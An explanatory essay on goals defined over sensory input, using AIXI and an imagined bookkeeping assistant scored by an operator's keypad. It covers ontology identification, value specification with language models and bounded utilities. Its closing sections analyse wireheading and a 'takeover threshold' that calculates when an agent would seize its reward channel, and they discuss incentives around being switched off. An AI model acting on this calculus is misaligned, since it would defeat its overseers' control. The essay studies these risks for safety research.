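# Goals defined over sensory input, as in AIXI, for early AI systems

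## What is a goal defined over sensory input, and how does AIXI have one?

An artificial agent that plans ahead needs a way to rank the futures its actions might bring about. It usually has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible future, and it takes the action with the highest expected number. Designers can make this function depend on the state of the world, such as how many invoices a firm has paid correctly or whether a bridge is still standing. A sensory goal is a utility function that depends only on the agent's inputs and the record of its own actions. Those inputs might be a camera image, the text of a message, or a score that an overseer sends for the day's work.

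The standard example of a goal defined over sensory input is that of AIXI, a mathematical model of a general agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that it learns to act from numerical rewards, and its goal is to maximize the sum of the rewards it receives. AIXI cannot be built, but its goal can be written as a single bracketed term in a formula, so it is useful for explaining exactly what a sensory goal is.

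### The loop of actions and percepts

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) describes an agent as a system that exchanges signals with an environment in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment responds with an input, called a percept, which consists of an ordinary observation $o_k$ and a real-valued reward $r_k$. These signals are the agent's only access to the environment. The interaction history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and the agent's policy is the rule that maps this history to its next action.

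"Environment" here means everything the agent interacts with through its inputs and outputs, including people. Hutter expects that humans will eventually be the part of the environment that matters. He gives this as the reason that only the agent receives rewards, since we want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, not the other way around. Rewards may be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

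Our running example is an assistant that keeps the accounts of a small firm, with one cycle per day. Its action is everything it writes, files and sends that day. Its observation is the documents and messages it receives, plus a camera picture of the office. In the evening, its operator types a score from 0 to 1 on a keypad she holds, and that score is the day's reward. The assistant plans over 1,000 days, so its total reward will be between 0 and 1,000. The keypad, its cable and the memory cell where the score is stored form the reward channel, the physical and computational path by which the number reaches the agent. Hutter's notation includes the reward, $r_k$, but none of this hardware.

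### AIXI's decision rule

With a fully known environment the agent's problem would be easy to state and, in principle, to solve: list every way of behaving, work out the total reward for each, and take the best. Hutter finds nothing remarkable in that, since the assumption of a known environment has removed the difficulty. AIXI is his proposal for the case where the environment is unknown. In cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles it takes the action

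$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might completely describe the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum limits it to programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Such a program reproduces the history so far and then continues with the particular future being considered.

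Each program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight. This is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences. It combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. AIXI needs no separate rule for learning, because a program drops out of the sum as soon as its output conflicts with the history. It also needs no separate treatment of chance, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

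Suppose that after a few weeks only two programs still fit everything the assistant has received. (In reality infinitely many would, and they would be much longer.) One is 100 bits long and describes an operator who scores reports on accuracy. The other is 102 bits long and describes an operator who scores them on length. Because the accuracy program is two bits shorter, it gets four times the weight, so the assistant in effect gives the two programs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The assistant can send a short, accurate report or a long, padded one. The accuracy program prints a score of 0.9 for the short report and 0.3 for the long one, while the length program prints 0.2 and 0.9. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for the short report and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 for the long one.

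The remaining part of the formula is the string of alternating operations on the left. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might come back, and each $\max$ picks the best action. They have to alternate in order of time because the agent will have seen today's percept when it chooses tomorrow's action. Suppose the assistant has two days left. The short report brings 0.76 today in expectation, and it also reveals which operator the assistant has, since a score of 0.9 rules out the length program and a score of 0.2 rules out the accuracy program. Either way, the assistant will know tomorrow which report earns 0.9, so the two days together are worth 1.66. A fixed plan of sending two short reports, regardless of tonight's score, would be worth only 1.52. AIXI carries out this calculation over every branch of possible actions and percepts up to the last cycle of its life. *Embedded Agency*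 (2019) points out that because AIXI counts future reward, it may explore for the sake of what it will learn.

The goal is the bracketed sum of rewards, $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$, and the rest of the equation is prediction and search. If the assistant's operator cares about accurate books, that affects the assistant's choice only through the scores that the accuracy program prints. It matters that the sum covers the whole remaining life, and Hutter returns to chess to show why. A player that receives a reward only on winning, and looks no further ahead than the next reward, has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Even with finer rewards, such as for the number of pieces on the board, it would play very badly if it looked only one move ahead.

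### A model and not a design

No computer, however fast, can run this rule, because the innermost sum ranges over infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will keep producing output and which will stop forever. For a finite lifetime, however, Hutter calls AIXI's actions limit-computable, which means that a machine could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but no one could ever be certain that it had settled. A cut-down version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$. Its computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and when $l$ is 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

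Rougher approximations exist. In 2012 Hutter judged MC-AIXI-CTW the best of them. This algorithm had learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. These games are much simpler than a job like keeping a firm's accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes such formal pictures of AI as "far from being a blueprint for a solution", and this seems the right way to view AIXI. The web demonstration *AIXIjs* presents it as an attempt to define rational behaviour, on minimal assumptions about the environment, if computation were no obstacle. This removes bad planning and slow learning almost entirely, so the agent's behaviour follows from its goal and its prior.

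AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its programs $q$ can contain a full description of AIXI. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic" because they sit outside the world and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. This is an idealisation for the bookkeeping assistant, whose processor is in the same office as the operator's desk. But even in Hutter's model, the keypad and its cable are part of the environment, so a program $q$ can describe them, including what would arrive as $r_k$ if somebody cut the cable or pressed the keys.

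### Four kinds of goal

Since the goal sits in its own bracket, a theorist can take it out and put in something else while leaving the prediction and the search much as they were. People have proposed several replacements, and arguments about "AIXI-like" agents often go wrong because the parties have different ones in mind. For the assistant, the main options come to this:

| Kind of goal | What the utility function takes as input | The assistant's version | What a typed score of 1 amounts to |
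|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sum | The rewards received | The total of the 1,000 daily scores | One more unit of the thing it pursues |
| History function | The whole sequence of actions and percepts | The number of days on which the ledger on its screen balances and no complaint arrives | Nothing, unless the function happens to count it |
| World-model goal | The agent's inferred model of its environment | The number of invoices that the firm has in fact paid correctly | A clue to whether the books are right |
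| Learned goal | Something the agent must first find out from evidence | Whatever the operator wants done with the accounts | Evidence of what she wants |

The reward sum is a special case of a history function, and both are goals defined over sensory input. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) works with the wider class, in which the utility function takes a complete sequence of perceptions. Ring and Orseau do the same in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their utility function $u(h)$ gives every history $h$ a value between 0 and 1, and a second function sets how much each future step counts. For AIXI, $u(h)$ is the latest reward. Another of their agents receives no reward but has a target it can recognise from its observations, and $u(h)$ is 1 at the step when the target appears and 0 at all others. Each step of delay halves the value, which favours reaching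 the target sooner. A third agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops the mathematics for a much broader range of utilities over histories.

However elaborate the history function is, it takes as input only what the agent can see, not what is going on elsewhere. The post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* makes this criticism of an earlier proposal to replace the sum of rewards with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and observations. Many ordinary human goals concern things the person will not directly perceive. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to bring about a result she will not directly perceive.

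The same difference can show up in the assistant's office. Suppose two ways of closing the books are equally likely to produce any given sequence of scores and messages over the rest of the 1,000 days, but one leaves errors in a twentieth of the invoices, and nobody will ever find them. An assistant with the reward sum as its goal has no reason to prefer either method. An assistant with a world-model goal has a reason to avoid the errors, because its model includes the invoices and their errors, even if the errors never affect its inputs.

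Sensory goals and world-model goals differ in what the agent evaluates when it looks ahead. With a sensory goal, it evaluates the percepts that a plan will bring. With a world-model goal, it evaluates the states of affairs that its current model predicts the plan will bring about, and it uses percepts to keep that model accurate. A world-model goal is still, in a sense, a function of the interaction history, because the agent computes everything from its inputs and from what its designers put in at the start. But every possible policy maximises some history function, such as the one that assigns utility 1 to histories in which each action is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 to all others. This construction doesn't explain why an agent acts as it does, so we learn very little from the fact that some history function fits its behaviour.

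An agent with a learned goal starts out uncertain about what to maximise and has some procedure for treating experience as evidence about it. With the other three goals, the designer supplies a finished function. When the operator types 0.4 after a long report, an assistant with a learned goal becomes less confident that she likes long reports, whereas an assistant that adds up scores would count the 0.4 itself as a loss. How the learning assistant behaves depends heavily on the procedure and on whether it could gain anything by distorting the evidence.

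Writers on AIXI also disagree about whether to say it has a utility function. Some hold that it has none. It has an input for reward and a set of programs that predict what will arrive there, and it takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but it never computes how good anything is. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead describes AIXI as an agent with a prior, a utility function on histories, a discount function, a set of actions and a set of observations, and derives the utility function from the reward. Ring and Orseau do much the same. Wyeth and Hutter say that standard AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and that other utility functions require a generalisation, which both camps could probably accept.

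The second usage is mathematically sound. The sum of the rewards is a function of the history, so on that usage AIXI has a sensory goal. But the objectors have a point. An assistant that sums rewards depends on a human operator to do the evaluation and send it the resulting numbers. The ledger-watching assistant in the table also has a sensory goal, but its designer has to write the evaluation into the program, including what counts as a complaint.

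### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because of what it leads to. For the assistant that adds up its scores, the total is the only final goal. Correct books, the operator's good temper, her continued health and a working keypad are instrumental goals, to the extent that each makes high scores more likely. Hutter discusses similar instrumental behaviour in an imagined robot with AIXI as its brain. He thinks it would probably improve itself, since that helps to increase reward, and would probably copy itself if it believed that copies served its goals. He also lists manipulating or threatening the teacher who gives the rewards among the matters to investigate before anyone releases such a robot.

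An agent pursues an instrumental goal only as long as it serves the agent's final goal. If the operator began scoring reports by length, the reward-sum assistant would pad its reports as soon as it noticed, and doing so would be fully consistent with its goal. An assistant whose final goal was correct books would keep checking the invoices and accept the lower scores, unless low scores threatened its ability to do the work at all. While the operator scores honestly and nobody else can reach the keypad, the two assistants might be very hard to tell apart by their behavior. Wireheading occurs when an agent raises the sensed quantity by interfering with its source or channel instead of achieving what the designer meant the quantity to measure. For example, the assistant might press the keys itself or feed its own numbers into the cable. Ring and Orseau study wireheading with the delusion box,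 a formal device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

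## Why is a sensory goal easier to write than a goal about the world?

A programmer can write the assistant's reward goal before the assistant has learned anything about the firm. The goal of serving the operator well sounds just as simple, and a human bookkeeper would probably find it the more natural instruction, but it is much harder to turn into code. Suppose the assistant already has a planner that lists possible futures and calls a function named `value` to rate each of them. For the reward goal, the function could look like this:

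```
value(future):
    total = 0
    for each day in future:
        total = total + day.score
    return total
```

For the goal of serving the operator well, it might begin like this:

```
value(future):
    operator = find_operator(future)
    return how_well_served(operator, future)
```

Both functions are short, but only the reward function is complete. Its `day.score` refers to a number between 0 and 1 that arrives in a memory cell the programmer chose. The other function relies on `find_operator` and `how_well_served`, which nobody has written. `find_operator` has to search a possible future, in whatever form the assistant's learned model represents it, and identify one particular person. `how_well_served` then has to judge how well that future serves her. The programmer must write both before the model exists, without knowing how it will represent people, offices or invoices.

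### Looking inside the model

A goal about the world is hardest to write for AIXI, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. Every program that stays in AIXI's sum outputs percepts in the same format, so it produces a number in the reward position however it works internally. The reward function uses only that number.

The worked example of AIXI's decision rule had a 100-bit program that "describes an operator who scores reports on accuracy". That description was for human readers. The program itself doesn't have to label anything "operator", and a different program could output the same scores without containing anything a person would recognise as an operator.

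The article *ontology identification*, on the forum LessWrong, explains this using a webcam. Designers know what the final output of one of AIXI's programs means, because it has to match the bits coming from the webcam. They don't know what anything else in the program means. Even if the program contains a model of the world that is accurate to the atom, they don't know the model's format or where to find it.

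In an extreme case the article also gives, a program might predict AIXI's inputs successfully by simulating a large universe in which a civilisation evolves and sets about predicting them. To learn from that program how much diamond there is around AIXI, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and decode its members' thoughts, and this would work only if one of them had already worked out the answer. For this reason, designers can make AIXI maximise any direct function of its inputs but not a quantity in the outside world.

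A designer might try to avoid this problem by writing a goal about pictures of the thing. For example, an assistant's utility function could count the days on which the camera shows a smiling operator. The function would be complete again, but it would be a sensory goal, and a photograph of a smiling operator taped in front of the lens would satisfy it.

### When the model changes

Suppose the programmer gets past this obstacle by building the first model by hand, so that she knows exactly where it represents the operator. The assistant will still improve its model as evidence comes in. The early model might contain one person at the keypad, and by spring a better model might contain two, the operator on most days and her deputy on Fridays, who want different things from the accounts. The old code for `find_operator` doesn't specify which of them to return, or whether to return both, whereas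 the reward function still adds up Friday's score as it would any other day's.

De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology, in his sense, is the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers teach it classical physics and define temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent moves to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all.

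De Blanc points out that a goal defined over percepts avoids an ontological crisis, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the rest of the agent's ontology changes. He names AIXI as an agent with such a goal. He still finds this approach unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about how it changes its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and it comes from an outside system that the agent may try to manipulate.

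De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. If the old utility function $U$ rates states of the old model, and a function $\phi$ converts states of the new model into states of the old one, then applying $\phi$ and then $U$ rates states of the new model. To find a good $\phi$, he also looks for a conversion in the opposite direction. If the agent converts a state of the new model to the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and converts the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold with the models swapped. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see. He measures the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and has a program search for the pair of conversions that minimizes the total.

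He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and has the goal of standing in the one at the right end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five cells. The best conversion from ten runs of the search matched the new left end with the old left end and the new right end with the old right end. It matched the second cell with the old second cell and the fourth with the old third, and split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end of the longer corridor and 0 to every other cell, as most people would expect.

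This is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so a sensory goal would still have worked after the discovery without translation. If its goal had instead been to stand in the second cell from the left, which looks just like the third, the same conversion would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. That may be a sensible compromise, but nothing in the corridor shows that it is right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of hidden states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

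In the best-known test case, Yudkowsky (2015, *Diamond maximizer*) asked for the formula of an agent that, given vast computing power, would create as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition, which removes any argument about what people value. Arbital, the website that hosted the problem, defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, and counts the time that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms.

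*Ontology identification* describes a case in which the designers know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an agent like AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, and in its model the number 6 stands for carbon. Its utility function measures diamond by counting the 6s that are bound to exactly four other 6s. The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses allow atoms to have parts, so the simplest one that fits is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will now try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in our universe.

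An agent that can adopt the new physics may do no better. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a system whose programmers train it on examples labelled by how much diamond they contain, and write a tool to find the atoms in its first model. If its later model has protons, neutrons and electrons as basic objects instead of atoms, the tool may find no carbon. Suppose the system gives this new physics a probability of 99.9%. Under that physics, the tool would count zero diamonds whether the system filled a warehouse with them or did nothing, so the system would choose between plans based only on the remaining 0.1%.

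A chemist would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, together with their electrons. The article calls this step utility rebinding and reports that no one has proposed a formula for it. Rebinding is difficult partly because it can involve a choice of values. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts towards diamond. The article compares this with asking how much a chimpanzee should matter to someone who has only had to care about people. Letting the agent ask its programmers might help with such cases, but the agent would need a description of who they are, and if that description mentions carbon atoms, it can fail to find them for the same reason.

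This problem could affect early AI systems, even though new laws of physics are rare. *Ontology identification* argues that a system would probably meet it much sooner, when it finds a more efficient way to represent the things it already knows about. The assistant with two people at its keypad, for example, can get into difficulty without any new physics.

Sensory goals have a weaker version of the problem. De Blanc assumes that an agent's inputs and outputs are fixed features of its body, and he leaves open what to do when someone replaces its sensors or motors. If the firm replaced the keypad with an app that takes ratings out of five stars, somebody would have to decide how many points a star is worth. That decision concerns only the input's format, and whoever installs the app can write it in one line of code.

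### The operator's part of the work

The reward function is short partly because it leaves the hardest task to the operator. She reads the report, remembers what she asked for, notices that a supplier has complained, weighs all this and types 0.7. She works out in her head everything that `how_well_served` was supposed to compute, and the code only collects the result. A fair comparison of the two goals would count her judgement as part of the reward goal's specification, which would then no longer look simple.

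Some short sensory goals don't need an operator to hand out scores. In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an agent could acquire curiosity and creativity by seeking observations with regularities that are new to it but quick to learn. This goal is defined over the agent's own history. Soares replies that an agent could satisfy it by building devices that show it long streams of encrypted data and then reveal the key. Each key would turn apparent noise into a simple pattern, so the agent would learn a great deal by the goal's measure without discovering anything a scientist would care about.

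In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed replacing the operator with a trained recogniser. It would learn to detect happiness from faces, voices and body language, and a more intelligent system would then act to maximise the detected happiness. Soares objects that the most efficient way to do this would be to manufacture huge numbers of simple puppets that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard later accepted the objection.

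A comment in the discussion *the problem with aixi* generalises from such cases. If a utility function takes only a sensory channel as input, it is either wrong or contains a hidden second learning system that works out what the inputs reveal about the world. The ledger-watching assistant is an example, because a complaint can be too polite for a simple rule to recognise, and a ledger can balance even when half the invoices are wrong. With the reward goal, the operator serves as the second learning system, and she does this very well without anyone having to program her.

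With the keypad, the programmer doesn't have to write down what good bookkeeping is, but the firm has to judge the work every evening for 1,000 days, and the scores can be no better than what the operator notices. This may be reasonable for a modest system whose work she can check. Soares expects such a system to behave as intended only until it gains decisive control over its reward channel.

### Can language models supply the missing concepts?

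Soares had already suggested a way round writing the concept by hand. Nobody can write a rule that recognises cats in a video, but programmers can train a system to recognise them from examples, and something similar might work for values. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, have since acquired usable versions of many human concepts without anyone defining them. The unfinished function might now look like this:

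```
value(future):
    return ask_model("Is the operator well served?", describe(future))
```

Whether this makes goals about the world easy to specify is disputed. The 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that it has at least become much easier. It criticises earlier writing by people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky worked. The argument distinguishes between a system understanding human values, making that understanding available as a function people can query, and caring about those values and acting on them. The post's claim is only about the queryable function. Such a function is more valuable than understanding alone, because a system that understands human values could still lie or stay silent.

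The evidence was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally typed. Soares had once used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, as a fairly realistic picture of how an AI system might go wrong. According to the post, AI systems of the near future were unlikely to fail dramatically at tasks like that. On this view, people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. The post concedes that the problem of specifying values was not completely solved, and it does not claim that GPT-4 cared about anything.

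According to the post, MIRI's side answers that the hard part was always making an AI system care about human values, and that the argument was never about whether it would understand them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. The post replies that MIRI's writers had said it was hard both to specify values and to get a system to pursue them, so evidence about the first task should count even if it doesn't bear on the second. This seems right as far as it goes, since Soares wrote in 2015 that specifying values by hand was "difficult if not impossible".

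In the discussion that followed, defenders of the older view argued that training tends to correct false beliefs about psychology or chemistry because they cause mistakes on many tasks, whereas a system with the wrong preferences need not be any worse at chemistry. Critics answered that trainers choose what to penalise, and can penalise a bad choice as heavily as a false statement. The defenders replied that a system with quite different aims from its trainers would receive the same feedback as one that shared their aims, if it had worked out that pleasing them would help it get what it wanted. This argument is about the gap between the reward that programmers code and the goal that a trained system ends up with, so changing how `value` is written will not settle it.

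Another objection concerns the function itself. A judge as reliable as an ordinary person may be good enough for answering questions, but the planner in our example searches through possible futures for the one with the highest rating. If the rating misses something that people care about, the search can push that thing to an extreme. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned in 2014 that an optimiser often sets the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. A language model that judged nearly every ordinary day's bookkeeping correctly could still give its highest rating to some bizarre arrangement that no one had thought to ask about. The reasoning in the 2023 post implies that perfection is an unfair standard, since the older essays asked only for a person's ordinary judgement. That is a fair reply to the charge that models lack common sense, but a planner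 can still exploit ordinary judgement.

It also matters whether a model learns people's fundamental values or only their surface preferences, which Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) set out to measure in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They expect a system that has learned the deeper values to generalise human intentions robustly. A small set of examples can easily leave it unclear which a model has learned. If the operator's favourite reports have all been both candid and formal, a model might learn to value candour or just formality, and its response to a candid report in casual language would help show which. Researchers have not always been clear about which they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports that, of 94 annotated papers on value alignment, most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead.

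The new function also leaves `describe` unwritten. A language model rates text, so `describe` must first turn the predicted future into text. If the assistant plans in words, this may be easy, and then language models remove much of the old obstacle. If its model of the world is one of AIXI's programs, or any other structure that people can't read, `describe` is as hard to write as `find_operator` was. The description would also have to be accurate, because the language model would rate it and not the future itself. After his happiness recogniser, Bill Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions to try to compute utility directly from the learned model of the world.

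Language models have weakened the claim that nobody can tell a machine what "well served" means, but they have not given the programmer anything as definite as the number in the memory cell.

### What the sum of scores leaves open

Even the reward goal needs some care if rewards are unbounded or the agent runs forever, because every policy could then have infinite expected utility, and the agent couldn't compare them. Bounding and discounting the rewards avoids this. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the reward at step $t$ has weight $\gamma_t$, the weighted total can't exceed $\sum_t \gamma_t$. With weights of $\frac12, \frac14, \frac18$ and so on, that limit is 1, however long the agent runs.

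De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proves that without a bound on utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, given two assumptions. The first is that the agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and that a program can calculate a lower limit for each of these probabilities. The second is that the utility function is unbounded in a way that a program can verify, meaning that for any number, some finite run of percepts guarantees at least that much utility.

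Suppose one environment has probability 1/2 and gives utility 2, another has probability 1/4 and gives utility 4, another has probability 1/8 and gives utility 8, and so on forever. Each contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. De Blanc proves that an agent like AIXI always has to consider environments of this kind. The proof uses the fact that short programs can print very large numbers. If $B(n)$ is the largest number printed by any of the first $n$ programs on a list of all programs, then $B(n)$ infinitely often exceeds any given function that a computer can calculate. For each of these numbers, the proof constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and then gives at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function, so infinitely many of them have enough utility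 that their probability times their utility is at least 1.

These environments deliver their utility whatever the agent does. If the operator could type any whole number on the keypad, the short report and the padded one would both have infinite or undefined expected scores, so the assistant would have no basis for choosing between them. De Blanc's proof applies only where utility depends on perceptions alone, an assumption he finds questionable, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that wants unlimited diamonds in the world. Such an agent could still face a similar series, because a short program might also describe a world with an enormous number of diamonds.

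A different problem is that a history can stop. AIXI can't rule out programs that eventually stop producing output, so its beliefs include hypotheses that predict the next few percepts and then nothing. The probabilities of all the possible next percepts may therefore add up to only 0.9. When Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to general utilities over histories in 2025, they had to decide how to interpret the missing 0.1. It could be the chance that the interaction ends, which many writers treat as the agent's death, or it could be ignorance about what comes next.

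Their "perilous" environment shows why this matters. At each step the agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and its reward is the number of the action it chose. Action 1 is safe. Each time the agent chooses action 2, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. On the standard definition of value, which counts only the rewards the agent receives before the end, the two constant policies are worth

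$$V(\text{always } 1)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 1=1$$

$$V(\text{always } 2)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\cdots=\tfrac23$$

In the second line, one factor of $2^{-t}$ is the discount and the other is the probability of having survived $t$ risky choices. Always choosing 2 would be worth 2 without the danger, but the danger makes the safe policy better.

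Wyeth and Hutter's alternative treats the missing probability as ignorance. The agent considers every way of filling the gap and assumes the worst one. Here, this makes the agent less cautious, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of the risky policy above 2/3. The guaranteed rewards add another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, and the risky policy now has a higher value than the safe one. If 0 were a possible reward and none were negative, the worst continuation would give no reward, and both interpretations would give the policy the same value.

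The zero point of the scale matters too. Subtracting 3 from both rewards gives a reward of −2 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. If the interaction never ended, this would not change which policy is better. But in the perilous environment, counting only rewards received before the end, the risky policy is now better, at −1/3 against −2 for the safe one, because an early end spares the agent further losses. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on "suicidal" behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative. A programmer who writes "add up the scores" has therefore also decided, perhaps without noticing, what value to give being switched off.

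Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program falling silent corresponds to a real chance of death, and they don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. But they find the worst-case reading easier to compute in one respect. Under that reading, a machine that can approximate the utility function from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value, can approximate the value of the best policy in the same way. This isn't always possible under the death reading.

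Wyeth and Hutter also show that some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and receives $1-1/t$ if it presses at step $t$. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. To rule out such cases, they require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The utility function in the button example is not continuous. For the first 999,999 steps, a history in which the agent presses at step one million is the same as one in which it never presses, yet their utilities are almost 1 and 0.

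The bookkeeping assistant's goal meets all these conditions. The assistant's scores and lifetime are bounded, and a day when it doesn't run adds nothing to its total. So if the firm switched it off for good after day 600 of its 1,000 days, it could miss out on up to 400 points.

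## Why would a weak system with a sensory goal cooperate with people?

The assistant could lose 400 points if the firm switches it off early, so the firm has some power over it. It keeps good accounts as long as that looks like the best way to get high scores. This is instrumental cooperation, which means working with people because it serves the agent's goal, not because the agent values them or the work.

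The assistant could also try to seize the keypad and type its own scores. A weak system is one that would probably fail to take and keep control of its reward channel against human opposition. For some goals, the likelihood of failure is enough to make the attempt a bad choice.

### A lower chance of success and a weaker motive

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He thought that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. One is to acquire resources, since money, computers and energy help with almost any goal. An assistant whose only goal is high scores could use all three to take and keep control of its keypad.

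Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less threatening when an AI system might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. A lower chance of success makes a conflict less dangerous for people and gives the system less reason to start one. In Shulman's view, the system's choice depends mainly on how much it expects to get by cooperating, compared with what it would get from winning or losing a conflict. His argument is about systems with more or less arbitrary preferences and no concern for humans. The assistant's desire for high scores fits that description, as would a desire for paperclips.

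### The takeover threshold

Let $C$ be the utility the system expects from cooperating, $S$ the utility of seizing its reward channel successfully, and $F$ the utility of trying and failing. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its expected utility is $pS + (1-p)F$. The system does better by trying when this exceeds $C$. Provided that $S$ is greater than $F$, we can rearrange the inequality to get

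$$p > p^* = \frac{C-F}{S-F}$$

The quantity $p^*$ is the takeover threshold, the probability of success above which seizing the reward channel has higher expected utility than cooperating.

Suppose the assistant is at the start of its 1,000 days and expects honest work to earn 0.9 a day, so $C = 900$. If it seized the keypad at once and typed 1 every evening, it would get $S = 1{,}000$. If it tried and failed, the firm would switch it off before it had earned anything, so $F = 0$. The threshold is then 900/1,000 = 0.9, and the assistant will cooperate unless it thinks it has more than a 90% chance of success.

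*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon's talk on joint work with Shulman, describes an AI system confined to a box. The system estimates that it has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20% chance of getting caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it gets a small but certain reward. The bookkeeping assistant would turn down a gamble with those odds, because an 80% chance of 1,000 points is worth 800 and cooperation is worth 900. If the operator typed only 0.4 a day for the same work, cooperation would be worth 400, the threshold would fall to 0.4, and the assistant would try to seize the keypad.

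The threshold also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a lenient firm responds by typing 0 for a week and then goes back to typing 0.9 a day. Failure now leaves the assistant with 993 × 0.9 = 893.7 points, only 6.3 fewer than if it had never tried, while success would still gain it 100 points. The threshold falls to 6.3/106.3, or about 0.06, even though the operator is as generous as before.

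The threat of being switched off would not deter the assistant if all its scores were negative. With a keypad that ran from −1 to 0, 1,000 days of good work would give it a total of about −100. Its total would be 0 if it were switched off at once, or if it seized the keypad and typed 0 every evening. The assistant would therefore rather try to seize the keypad than cooperate, however likely the attempt was to fail.

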